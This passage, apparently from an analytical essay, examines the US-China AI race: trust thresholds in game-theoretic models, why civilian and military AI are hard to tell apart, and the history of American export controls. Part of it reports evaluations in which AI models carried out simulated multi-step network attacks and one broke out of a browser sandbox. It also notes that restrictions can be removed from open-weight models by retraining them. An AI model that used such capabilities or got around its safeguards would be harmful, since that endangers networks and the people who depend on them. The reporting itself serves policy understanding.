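The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If an AI catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to stop becomes possible once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. As the essay notes, fear of losing does not change that figure, but it does affect how much trust an agreement needs. In the essay's model, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the trust threshold is about 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 0.62 if losing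 is three times as bad.

Estimates of the trust required therefore vary widely with the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy, so they assign illustrative payoffs of 10 to mutual cooperation and 1 to mutual defection. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that cooperates while the other cheats and 0 to the cheater, which would make cooperation best in every case. With those two figures swapped, as their argument requires, the threshold is one in nine, and a belief of 0.61 is more than enough. Their claim that verification could be far from perfect depends on a race being this much worse than mutual cooperation.

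*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models races in which the size of the winner's advantage varies. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the range of cases it calls "Trust", each state will pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pause too, and the probability it requires is the trust threshold. Suppose two evenly matched states consider catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good. With the paper's low setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas imply a threshold of about 0.79 if the winner takes everything and about 0.42 if the winner's advantage is 30% smaller. A government that puts the probability of its rival pausing at 0.61 would therefore race in the first case and pause in the second, even though it knows as much about its rival in both.

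Hidden progress makes restraint harder even when rivals know each other's aims. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research. They compare two outcomes, racing and "pacing", in which the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, as in a stag hunt. If a firm can conceal its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a state that could secretly turn civilian AI to military use would pose the same problem.

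However, uncertainty does not always make racing more likely. Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range of cases in which pausing is rational. They also suspect, following earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that not knowing who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain.

None of these models includes a rival whose aims are unknown. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, which they list as a limitation. Without that assumption, a rival with no aggressive plans might still race because it thought the dangers were small. A state would then have to learn how its rival judged those dangers, in addition to learning its aims.

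### Other reasons to race

Two countries may race for reasons other than doubt. Offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get, would say that a state gains more by competing while its rival holds back than by mutual restraint, because it gains primacy. James Johnson, whose work Kot discusses, sees American measures against Chinese AI as an attempt to preserve hegemony. Kot objects that such accounts neglect how each country reacts to the other. The objection is fair, but a state could both react to its rival and want primacy.

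Economic motives alone could explain why a country builds AI data centres. AI may raise productivity across whole economies, so the country might build the same data centres even if it had no rivals. Kot cites Paul Scharre's finding that military spending on AI is far below the level of an arms race, although countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their industries. This pattern fits the economic explanation, but it would also appear if governments considered civilian AI a source of military strength.

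A third possibility is that firms and officials push states into a race that does not serve the national interest. Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter blame entrepreneurs who profit from selling AI to armed forces, though Kot considers the evidence anecdotal. Commercial interests also differ. According to press accounts of the American export controls, technology companies wanted to keep selling chips abroad, while hawkish policymakers wanted to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI firms supported slowing AI development. Firms in an assurance game might well support a slowdown, but critics warned that government intervention could protect the incumbents' profits.

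The most useful evidence of whether doubt drives a government would come from cases in which trust changed but the payoffs did not. If a rival's AI became easier to identify as civilian while remaining just as powerful, a government driven by doubt should obstruct the rival less. One that wanted primacy would continue as before, and one that wanted only economic growth would have had little reason to obstruct anyone. How a government treats its allies would also be useful evidence, since a state seeking primacy has reason to hold back any country that might overtake it, including a trusted one. Public explanations are much weaker evidence, because a government seeking primacy would also claim to be acting out of fear. Records of private discussions would be better, particularly if they showed officials arguing over whether they could tell how a rival was using its technology.

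Most governments probably have several of these motives at once, and even a modest desire for profit or prestige makes doubt harder to overcome. In the original assurance game, competing alone was worth 3. Raising that value to 3.5 lifts the trust threshold from two-thirds to four-fifths. At 4, restraint is only as good as competing even when a state is certain that its rival will show restraint.

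## What makes AI hard to classify as civilian or military

The earlier examples assumed that a revisionist state's AI programme would look civilian nine times out of ten, but that figure was invented. To judge whether AI is really that hard to classify, we can examine it on the four attributes that make a battleship easy to recognise: physical properties, development pathway, deployment patterns and speed of conversion.

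The physical infrastructure behind AI is easy to detect, but it is weak evidence of how the AI will be used. The most capable systems are foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) notes that training one uses so much electricity and water, and gives off so much heat, that satellites and other sensors might detect it. Those signs would not show what the model was for, though some chips are slightly better evidence of military use. Armies in the field need durable, secure and reliable chips more than fast ones, and Hickey expects them to keep using older types even after they adopt foundation models. But an army that wants to sift satellite images or design weapons can do so in an ordinary data centre, partly with commercial chips.

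Civilian and military AI are also developed in much the same way at first. A developer first trains the model on an enormous general collection of data, much of it from the internet. The paths divide at fine-tuning, when the developer continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set. Hickey gives the example of a model that can already recognise objects and then learns from satellite and sensor data to spot an adversary's missiles on the move. The fine-tuning data would reveal a good deal about the owner's plans, but they are stored on the owner's premises, where other states cannot easily see them.

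A rival can learn little about whether AI is civilian or military from how it is deployed. Most AI work runs in large data centres, because small devices lack the space and power for the best models, so an army clerk and a supermarket buyer may be using the same servers. Because companies test their civilian models in public while armies test theirs in secret, what a rival sees is skewed towards the harmless uses.

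A civilian model can be converted to military use very quickly. Fine-tuning it for a new task takes far less data than the original training and costs far less. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit into relatively small files, so someone could copy them onto a military network without moving any chips. In some cases the model doesn't need retraining, and its owner only has to change who may use it and which requests it will refuse.

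### From chips to weapons

These answers work for a large general model in a data centre, but AI also runs inside missile-defence ships and drones. Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, divides the development and use of a foundation model into four stages. He rates how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military at each stage, based on his own judgement rather than measurements.

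| Stage | What it covers | Hickey's view of distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data, algorithms and computing power | Low for data, very low for algorithms, low to medium for computing power |
| Capabilities | What the trained model can do | Falls as models become more general, more expert in sensitive fields or harder to assess |
| Use cases | The equipment, software and information around the model | High for hardware, medium for software and information |
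| Deployment | How civilian and military users put models to work | Rises if the two groups use specialised models, falls if civilian progress carries over to armies |

A rival observing from orbit sees the inputs to AI. Hickey thinks inputs are generally the hardest part of AI to classify but also the least threatening, since chips and data only give a state the capacity to build a model.

The line between civilian and military almost disappears at the second stage. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence reports. Military strategy and running a company both require long-term planning. Hickey contrasts these general abilities with the AI in a self-driving car, which lacks the broader knowledge to be much use outside driving.

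A narrow model can still be dual-use, though. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours, including extremely toxic nerve agents. A list of molecules is a long way from a weapon, and arms control already covers chemical agents, but the model was still dangerous despite its narrow purpose.

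Outsiders may also struggle to find out what a model can do. A rival can estimate a missile's range from its tests. Developers can predict that a bigger model will be better in general, but they find it hard to predict how much better it will be at a particular task, so they have to test it to find out.

### Commercial models that can attack networks

In 2024, Hickey thought that the models of the day had very limited ability to inflict harm. That is no longer true of attacks on computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

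In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment.

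The results soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models confidently, but they show that both can finish The Last Ones.

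Companies train models like GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos to do many kinds of office and programming work. The institute thinks that attack skills increasingly appear as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a state that only wanted a model to write better software for its hospitals would also get one that is better at hacking, and a rival could not infer from that skill that the state had been planning attacks.

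Watching for new products would not be enough for the rival either. AISI points out that ability can jump between versions of the same model, as it did for Mythos Preview. The rival can at least test what is on sale. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. A foreign government could test it and learn that the ability existed, but not who else was using it or for what.

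The ranges were probably much easier to attack than most military targets. The networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Setting off alarms also carried no penalty. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

OpenAI's tests of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, went further. The company rates its models' cyber abilities on a scale where "Critical" is above "High". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser's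 security sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the company measured at least some of these abilities with looser safeguards than ordinary customers get. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had the model, its training records and outside experts, and still needed more than three weeks to decide. A foreign government would have none of these for an unreleased model.

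Two days after announcing the rating, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, so the model that met the definition of a critical cyber danger was also the company's best product for ordinary customers. A state with entirely peaceful aims would want it both for its general capability and for its cyber skills, because defenders need to find the flaws that attackers exploit before the attackers do.

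### One model with two sets of safeguards

On the same day that OpenAI announced Astra's rating, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, along with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable's safeguards block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At launch, it relaxed them for the life sciences, with looser cyber safeguards to follow "in the near future". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organisations could use Mythos.

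Anthropic had released an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the same principle in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5's safeguards passed risky questions to an older, weaker model that could not complete the task. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in what it described as a collaboration with the US government.

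Suppose a foreign intelligence agency opens an account to use Fable 5.1 and asks it to help disable a power grid. If the model refuses, the agency learns only what the public may do with it, not what vetted customers may do with the same weights or who those customers are. Anthropic could change both by editing its software and its customer list, without visibly changing the data centre.

Anthropic also mentions a "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards. It exists during training, and the company uses it in some of its tests. Anthropic offers customers only the public and trusted versions, so a suspicious rival would want to know who could get access to the rest.

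The safeguards still have a purpose, because Anthropic designed them to stop criminals and other bad actors, and they can do that without reassuring anyone abroad. Such safeguards are imperfect even against outsiders. When OpenAI tested whether models could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A restricted public version is a weak signal between states, though. A status-quo government would want the restrictions to keep dangerous tools from criminals. A revisionist government would also want them, to keep those tools from its rivals while its own agencies used the unrestricted version. A rival would therefore learn almost nothing about the government's intentions from the restrictions, as with a bare promise.

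Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to remove its restrictions. A rival can study the published model as closely as it likes, which it cannot do with Astra or Mythos, but it cannot study altered copies that others keep private.

### What armies already do with civilian models

Armies have been adopting these models for several years. Hickey lists two American commercial systems, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, that were being tested in 2024 for assessing battlefields and planning operations. He wrote that the United States and China were both known to be exploring military uses of foundation models, but that outsiders could not see which uses they were developing. According to The Ploughshares Monitor, Ukraine's armed forces used computer vision, which lets AI interpret images and video, to track Russian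 troops in drone and surveillance footage.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. The researchers did not say whether the army had put it into service. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once it had published the weights. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

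A rival that discovers an army using a commercial model knows that the use is military but has learned little about whether the state is dangerous, because the armies of peaceful states also write reports and order spare parts. Suppose 80% of peaceful states and 90% of revisionist ones would let their armies use commercial models. A rival that was 60% sure a state was peaceful should still be about 57% sure after discovering military use. In practice, its confidence would probably fall further if it had believed an earlier promise that the model was purely civilian.

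### Where the line returns

AI is easier to recognise as military once someone builds it into a weapon. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable because military equipment is specialised and observers can watch its testing and deployment. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that uses older, narrow AI. Aegis can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. Hickey recounts that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported American plans to rely on Aegis. Because the system would not have been very effective against Russian missiles, it helped the United States show that its concern was Iran.

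A state might want to reassure its rival about two AI systems. One is an Aegis-type targeting system on a warship, which the state says is there to stop medium-range missiles from a third country. The other is a general-purpose model that its army rents to keep units supplied with fuel and spare parts.

The rival can recognise the warship, follow its patrols and estimate the range of its interceptors from their tests. It knows the ship is military, and it can make a fair guess at what the ship can do. To use the system against the rival's long-range missiles, the state would probably have to change the hardware as well as the software, then test and deploy the result, which would give the rival several chances to notice.

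When an army rents an AI model, other states cannot easily tell what it uses the model for. An officer might ask how much fuel an armoured division needs to travel 300 kilometres and where to put the depots. The question and the answer are the same whether the division is going on exercise or invading a neighbour. If the officer then asks for a plan of attack, the same chips in the same building process the request. Even a spy who proved that the army was using the model for logistics would not have shown that it was using the model only for logistics.

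If the warship were as easy to read as the easy case in the earlier example, the rival's belief that the state is peaceful would reach 0.93, which is high enough for the rival to show restraint. That belief would reach only 0.61, too low for restraint, if the rented model were as hard to read as the hard case.

The ship is less reassuring if its software becomes more general. Hickey points out that a foundation model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict that of a longer-range one. The ship's interceptors would still limit what the crew could do with that prediction. But even an inspector standing next to a weapon would struggle to confirm which model it was running, because the owner could easily change the software afterwards. A command centre that uses a general model to direct autonomous weapons presents a similar problem, because the installation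 is recognisably military but the program is not.

Specialisation does not always make AI easier to classify either. Hickey observes that the AI in a drone differs from the AI in an office assistant, since a drone has to navigate and cannot wait for a distant data centre to reply. An expert who examined the two programs could probably tell them apart. But civilian drones have to navigate too, so this difference does not help a government distinguish an army's drones from a farmer's.

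AI may also help the observer. Cheap satellites and sensors produce more data than analysts can read, and Hickey thinks foundation models could find patterns that people would miss. A state that wanted to deceive such a system would have to produce false evidence that was consistent across photographs, radio signals and infrared images. But the same models make false text and pictures cheaper to produce, and Hickey leaves open whether governments will see each other more clearly.

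For the deployment stage, Hickey suggests measuring how much military capability improves when civilian capability improves. If a 10% civilian gain brought a 9% military gain, the ratio would be 0.9 and the two would be almost impossible to separate. In 2024 he judged the ratio low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armies had to test them and retrain their staff. The cyber results of 2026 suggest that it is now much higher for network attacks, because the target is another computer and nobody has to fit the model to a weapon. It is probably still low for a model guiding a missile.

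## How ties between firms, state and army shape a rival's suspicion

Governments do not fear all owners of the same chip equally. Taiwan's long dominance of advanced chipmaking has troubled the United States less than China's technological rise over the past decade. Kot concludes that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. A rival looking at a data centre wants to know both what the machines can do and whether the army could use them.

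In Kot's theory, a rival's suspicion depends largely on two features of the country developing the AI. One is civil-military integration, the sharing of technology, firms, staff and facilities between its defence and civilian industries. If an army regularly buys from ordinary software companies, a rival can expect whatever those companies invent to reach the army. The other is the state's control over business. A company that raises its money from private investors may be able to refuse a minister's request, whereas one that depends on cheap loans from state banks probably can't. The two features don't always go together, since a state-owned company may make only household appliances and a private company may make weapons.

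Companies that can refuse military work also make it harder to hide. A revisionist government would have to persuade them, pay them or overrule them, and any of these could leave a contract, a lawsuit or an angry employee for outsiders to find. A revisionist state's AI might therefore look civilian less often than the nine times in ten assumed so far, even though outsiders could learn no more from the chips themselves.

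The comparison with Taiwan shows that Washington reacts to more than the technology, but it doesn't show that the ties between Taiwan's companies and its army explain the different reaction. Taiwan is also a friend of the United States, and ambiguous technology does little to reduce an observer's trust in a friend.

Kot's master's thesis studies a single case, American policy towards China, and relies mainly on English-language sources. Kot accepts that the findings may not apply elsewhere, and that setting a free-market America against a state-run China risks a false contrast. The thesis also treats distinguishability as something observers perceive, so it is better evidence of how Washington has interpreted China's economy than of how that economy works.

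### How China's economy came to look military

Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese state owned the important banks and factories. From 1964 it built about 2,000 large and medium-sized plants in the interior to shield its industry from an American or Soviet attack. American officials saw no useful way to separate China's civilian economy from its military one.

After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping's government had arms factories make civilian goods, which made up more than 80% of the defence sector's annual output by the end of the 1990s. This produced companies that sold to ordinary customers but had military pasts. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecommunications company Huawei, came to Shenzhen with the army's Engineering Corps. In 2005 a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state defence company, set up a joint venture with the American defence contractor Harris. The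 venture reportedly made military-grade communications equipment for customers in China and Russia.

Large state companies acquired boards and outside shareholders, and private companies gained legal protection. Many Westerners assumed that China was becoming an ordinary market economy, although its leaders said otherwise. Kot recounts that when former president George H.W. Bush visited China in 1998, Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain that the country was turning its state enterprises into corporations without privatising them. Bush reportedly answered that "we know what's going on".

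China's leader Hu Jintao proposed "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and it became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in 2016. It aims to let the army draw on civilian technology, money and skilled people, partly by making it easier for private companies to win defence contracts. The state also increased its control over business around the same time. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. In 2018 the government told companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges to set up Communist Party cells. A 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let the internet regulator name a board member, who can reportedly veto content on the company's video app.

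The change may have been smaller than it looked from abroad. According to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development or production in 2016. Some scholars think that the party has influenced what private companies say more than what they do. Even a national strategy for military-civil fusion is ambiguous evidence of integration, because a government may campaign for it when its civilian and military industries are still largely separate.

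Foreign governments can't easily give China the benefit of the doubt, because its law obliges companies to help the state. A company that acts independently today may not do so next year. Antony Blinken, a former US secretary of state, said there was "really no distinction" in China between private companies and the state.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese army

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from among more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese army units and state defence companies published in 2020. AI still accounted for only about 1.9% of the army's public contracts between April and November of that year. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies less than about ten years old. Only 8% appeared in American export controls or sanctions. Some were in the business of buying foreign components and reselling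 them to army units and sanctioned defence companies.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, many of them newer than the traditional arms makers. The vast majority of these companies were not under American sanctions. But the traditional arms makers still led, and 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector.

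Many of those sales were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The researchers could see only public contracts, relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and could not tell whether the fusion strategy had brought the newcomers in. They showed that private companies supply the army, but not whether the state directs them to.

Restricting only the army is hard even when its suppliers are willing. Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies want advanced American chips, and 50 of them would pass some on to the army. If those 50 are mostly famous state arms makers, a blacklist might name 45 of them. If they are mostly small and new, it might name only 4, or 8%, which is the share in CSET's study. A ban on sales to the whole country would also cut off the 950 harmless companies. It would stop 5 more suppliers than the blacklist if the suppliers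 are famous, and 46 more if they are obscure.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the ban works and that Washington doesn't care much about the harmless companies. They still show how a government that only wanted to hold back an army could end up restricting an entire economy.

### From sorting customers to restricting a country

American policy moved in roughly this direction, but from a quite different starting point. In the 1980s, Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. Because the United States was content for the Chinese army to benefit, it did not need to know whether a buyer was civilian.

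That changed after the Chinese army attacked protesters in June 1989 and the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States stopped selling arms to China, but American companies still wanted to sell computers there. In 1996 the Commerce Department set separate limits for civilian and military customers. Companies could sell Chinese civilians computers capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for military customers was 2,000 million.

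Under the "China Rule" of 2007, the general US policy remained to approve exports for civilian use and deny those that would make "a direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities. Exporters needed a licence for 20 categories of sensitive product if they knew or suspected that the buyer intended a military use, and a "Validated End-User" programme let trusted civilian customers in China buy certain goods without one. In 2020, the United States exported to China about $22.6 billion of dual-use technology covered by its controls, 97.9% of it without a licence.

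The US government dealt with suspect buyers one at a time, mainly through the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that cannot freely buy controlled American technology. Kot counted the Chinese entries under each official reason for listing.

| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military end use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diverting goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diverting goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
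| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military end use accounts for 66% of the increase. The categories are approximate because Kot used an AI model to sort the official justifications, though Kot ran it again with a different prompt and checked the doubtful cases by hand.

The thesis interprets the growth of the list as a sign that Washington had come to see hidden military ties as a general feature of China's economy. That is plausible, since officials cited military-civil fusion in 175 of the listings. But in each listing, officials also thought they could tell who was working for the army. The list might have grown because they were looking harder or had become more willing to punish companies on the same evidence.

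The chip rules of October 2022 are better evidence for Kot's theory, because they largely stopped distinguishing between customers. They covered even commercial products that had not been modified for military use. Kot quotes export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who explained that the government now considered China's ability to make such chips and supercomputers a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". When the Commerce Department updated the rules a year later, it referred explicitly to military-civil fusion.

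### Companies that tried to clear their names

To escape suspicion, a company has to prove that it does not work for the army and would not do so if asked. In September 2012, the US House intelligence committee questioned a Huawei executive about the company's ties to the Communist Party. The committee later reported that Huawei had failed to give clear and complete information about its structure, how it made decisions and its relations with the government and army. Officials in several countries cited the report for years.

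Huawei did supply the Chinese army, so its case is weak evidence of whether an innocent company could clear its name. Even full disclosure would probably not have dispelled suspicion, because records can show who owns a company and what it has sold, but not whether it could refuse a future order from Beijing.

Two other companies, the smartphone maker Xiaomi and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, went to court after the Pentagon put them on its lists of Chinese military companies. According to press reports from August 2024 that Kot cites, legal pressure had led the Pentagon to drop Xiaomi and to decide to drop Hesai. Some analysts suspected that it had backed down to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court. If so, even a successful challenge doesn't settle whether a company has military ties, since outsiders can't tell whether the government lacked evidence or preferred not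 to show it.

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to keep its current list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The official rationale, which OpenSanctions reproduces, is that military-civil fusion gives the Chinese army technology from companies and universities that "appear to be civilian entities". By that reasoning, a company's civilian appearance does little to reduce suspicion.

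In June 2026 the list grew from 134 names to 188, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, found that 48 of the additions were subsidiaries of companies already on it. The additions included Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's leading AI developers, and the carmaker BYD. A year earlier, Kot had found neither Alibaba nor Baidu on any of the main American blacklists. The Chinese government and several of the companies denied the allegations, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026).

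The timing is hard to explain by military ties alone. The Pentagon announced a new version of the list in February, withdrew it, and issued an almost identical one in June, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). New evidence about the companies probably wasn't the main reason for the four-month delay.

### When a security rule becomes a bargaining chip

The Commerce Department also kept adding companies to its blacklist. *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, describes a round of additions on 16 September 2025 that included many technology firms accused of working with the Chinese army. Two weeks later the department tried to close a well-known loophole that let a blacklisted company buy through a subsidiary with a different name. Under the new "Affiliates Rule", any foreign company would face the same restrictions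 if blacklisted organisations owned at least half of it. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the restrictions would apply automatically, so officials would not have to find and list each subsidiary.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it for a year. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls, extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and gave no security reason for doing so. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States had agreed to suspend the rule in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

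China has similar lists and treats them the same way. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported on 9 November that the ban would stay suspended for another two months. On the same day, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported a matching extension for 11 American companies that China had barred from trading with it or making new investments there.

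The American rule on Chinese subsidiaries was in force for only a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, although it had become no easier to tell whether those subsidiaries served civilian or military purposes. Kot never claimed that distinguishability was the only influence on export controls, and this episode shows that a trade negotiation can outweigh it.

### How American policy looks from Beijing

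American officials have repeatedly tried to reassure China about the chip controls. In November 2022, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". In April 2023, the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation.

Beijing had good reasons to doubt them. The analyst who had found the economic damage disproportionate wrote that the controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". Washington had also used security measures for other ends. When it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it mainly cited breaches of sanctions on Iran, but Kot thinks it also wanted concessions in trade talks. And Western governments have put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little military use beyond the data their sensors collect.

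The Affiliates Rule gave Beijing another reason to doubt that the United States was acting only for security. If the United States needed the rule to keep its technology from the Chinese army, it is odd that it would give the rule up for rare earth minerals. But rare earths go into weapons as well as consumer goods, so a government that cared only about security might accept the trade.

Raimondo and Yellen may have been sincere. The Chinese army does want American technology, and CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found evidence that it was seeking advanced American-designed chips. If officials can't tell which Chinese companies would pass such chips on to the army, a government with purely military concerns might naturally choose a country-wide rule, but so might one that wants to keep China poor. Either government would offer the same assurances, so Beijing could learn almost nothing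 from them.

Washington's older policy of selling to Chinese civilians but refusing the army had given Beijing better evidence that the American quarrel was with the army. A United States that wanted to cripple China's economy would hardly have let $22 billion of sensitive technology go there in a year without licences. In 2022 Washington removed much of that evidence, perhaps because it could no longer tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. Kot uses the term "geoeconomic distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a legitimate economic measure from a predatory one. On this account, the difficulty of separating civilian from military industry in China led to American trade measures whose purpose was hard for Beijing to judge, and each government then had grounds for suspecting the other.

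### American firms through Chinese eyes

China could also apply Kot's tests to the United States, where the civilian and military sectors are closely connected. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and The Ploughshares Monitor dates the first American dual-use strategy to 1995. Kot cites the China scholar Tai Ming Cheung, who judges that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. Cheung also found that since the late 1990s China had considered the American defence industry both a serious threat and a model. Military-civil fusion borrows from what Chinese planners learned by studying American practice.

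A commentary in Asia Times pointed out after the June 2026 listings that both the United States and China increasingly depend on private companies for military advantage. This makes it awkward for Washington to treat China's military-civil fusion as uniquely sinister. American AI companies at first rejected defence work but later became much more open to it. Chatham House (2026) counts the rise of "patriotic tech", which blurs the line between civil and military, among the trends that could make the AI race more militarised. That blurring also fits the view of some Chinese military researchers that Google DeepMind is an extension of American power.

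US export controls weaken an argument Americans might make, that their companies are free to refuse the government. Chipmakers wanted to sell to China, and Washington stopped them. Blocking sales is different from ordering firms to build weapons, but it still shows Beijing that the American state can override the commercial interests of its most valuable technology firms.

Disputes between AI companies and the Pentagon are more encouraging evidence. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over whether the company could forbid uses of its models such as fully autonomous weapons. Such an argument would probably never have become public in a country where the state fully controlled business. But one company's refusal is a weak guarantee for a rival state if the Pentagon can get a similar model from another company. A Chinese analyst would also have noticed Anthropic's announced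 collaboration with the US government on Mythos 5 in June.

Much less is known about how Chinese leaders weigh these signs than about how American leaders read China. Kot studied only the American side, reasoning that Washington had more power to escalate and had changed its mind more. The thesis suggests that Marxism may make Chinese officials doubt that business and the state are separate, since Marx and Engels described the modern state as a committee for managing the affairs of the bourgeoisie. Kot leaves this idea for others to test, but if it is right, an American company would struggle to prove its independence to Beijing, no matter how often it defied the Pentagon.

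### Does hostility explain both the controls and the blurring?

Hostility alone might produce everything that Kot attributes to distinguishability. A government that already regards China as an enemy will restrict its technology, and will also tend to suspect every Chinese company of working for the army. In that case, the perceived blurring between companies and the army would not be the cause of the controls. In the 1950s, for example, Washington embargoed all trade with China after the two countries fought in Korea, and assumed that anything China gained would help its army.

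Kot takes this objection seriously but can't rule it out, partly because the thesis uses the strictness of export controls to measure how threatened Washington felt. To test whether fear causes controls, a researcher would need a separate measure of fear, such as officials' private assessments.

Kot proposes comparing two periods when the United States was equally hostile to China but found civilian and military uses easier to tell apart in one than in the other. If the ease of telling them apart matters, the controls should have been looser in the period when it was easier. Kot admits that history may not contain such a pair, but readers can look for one in the history that the thesis covers.

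| Period | Relations with China | Could Washington tell civilian from military? | American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Hostile | It saw no real difference | Total embargo |
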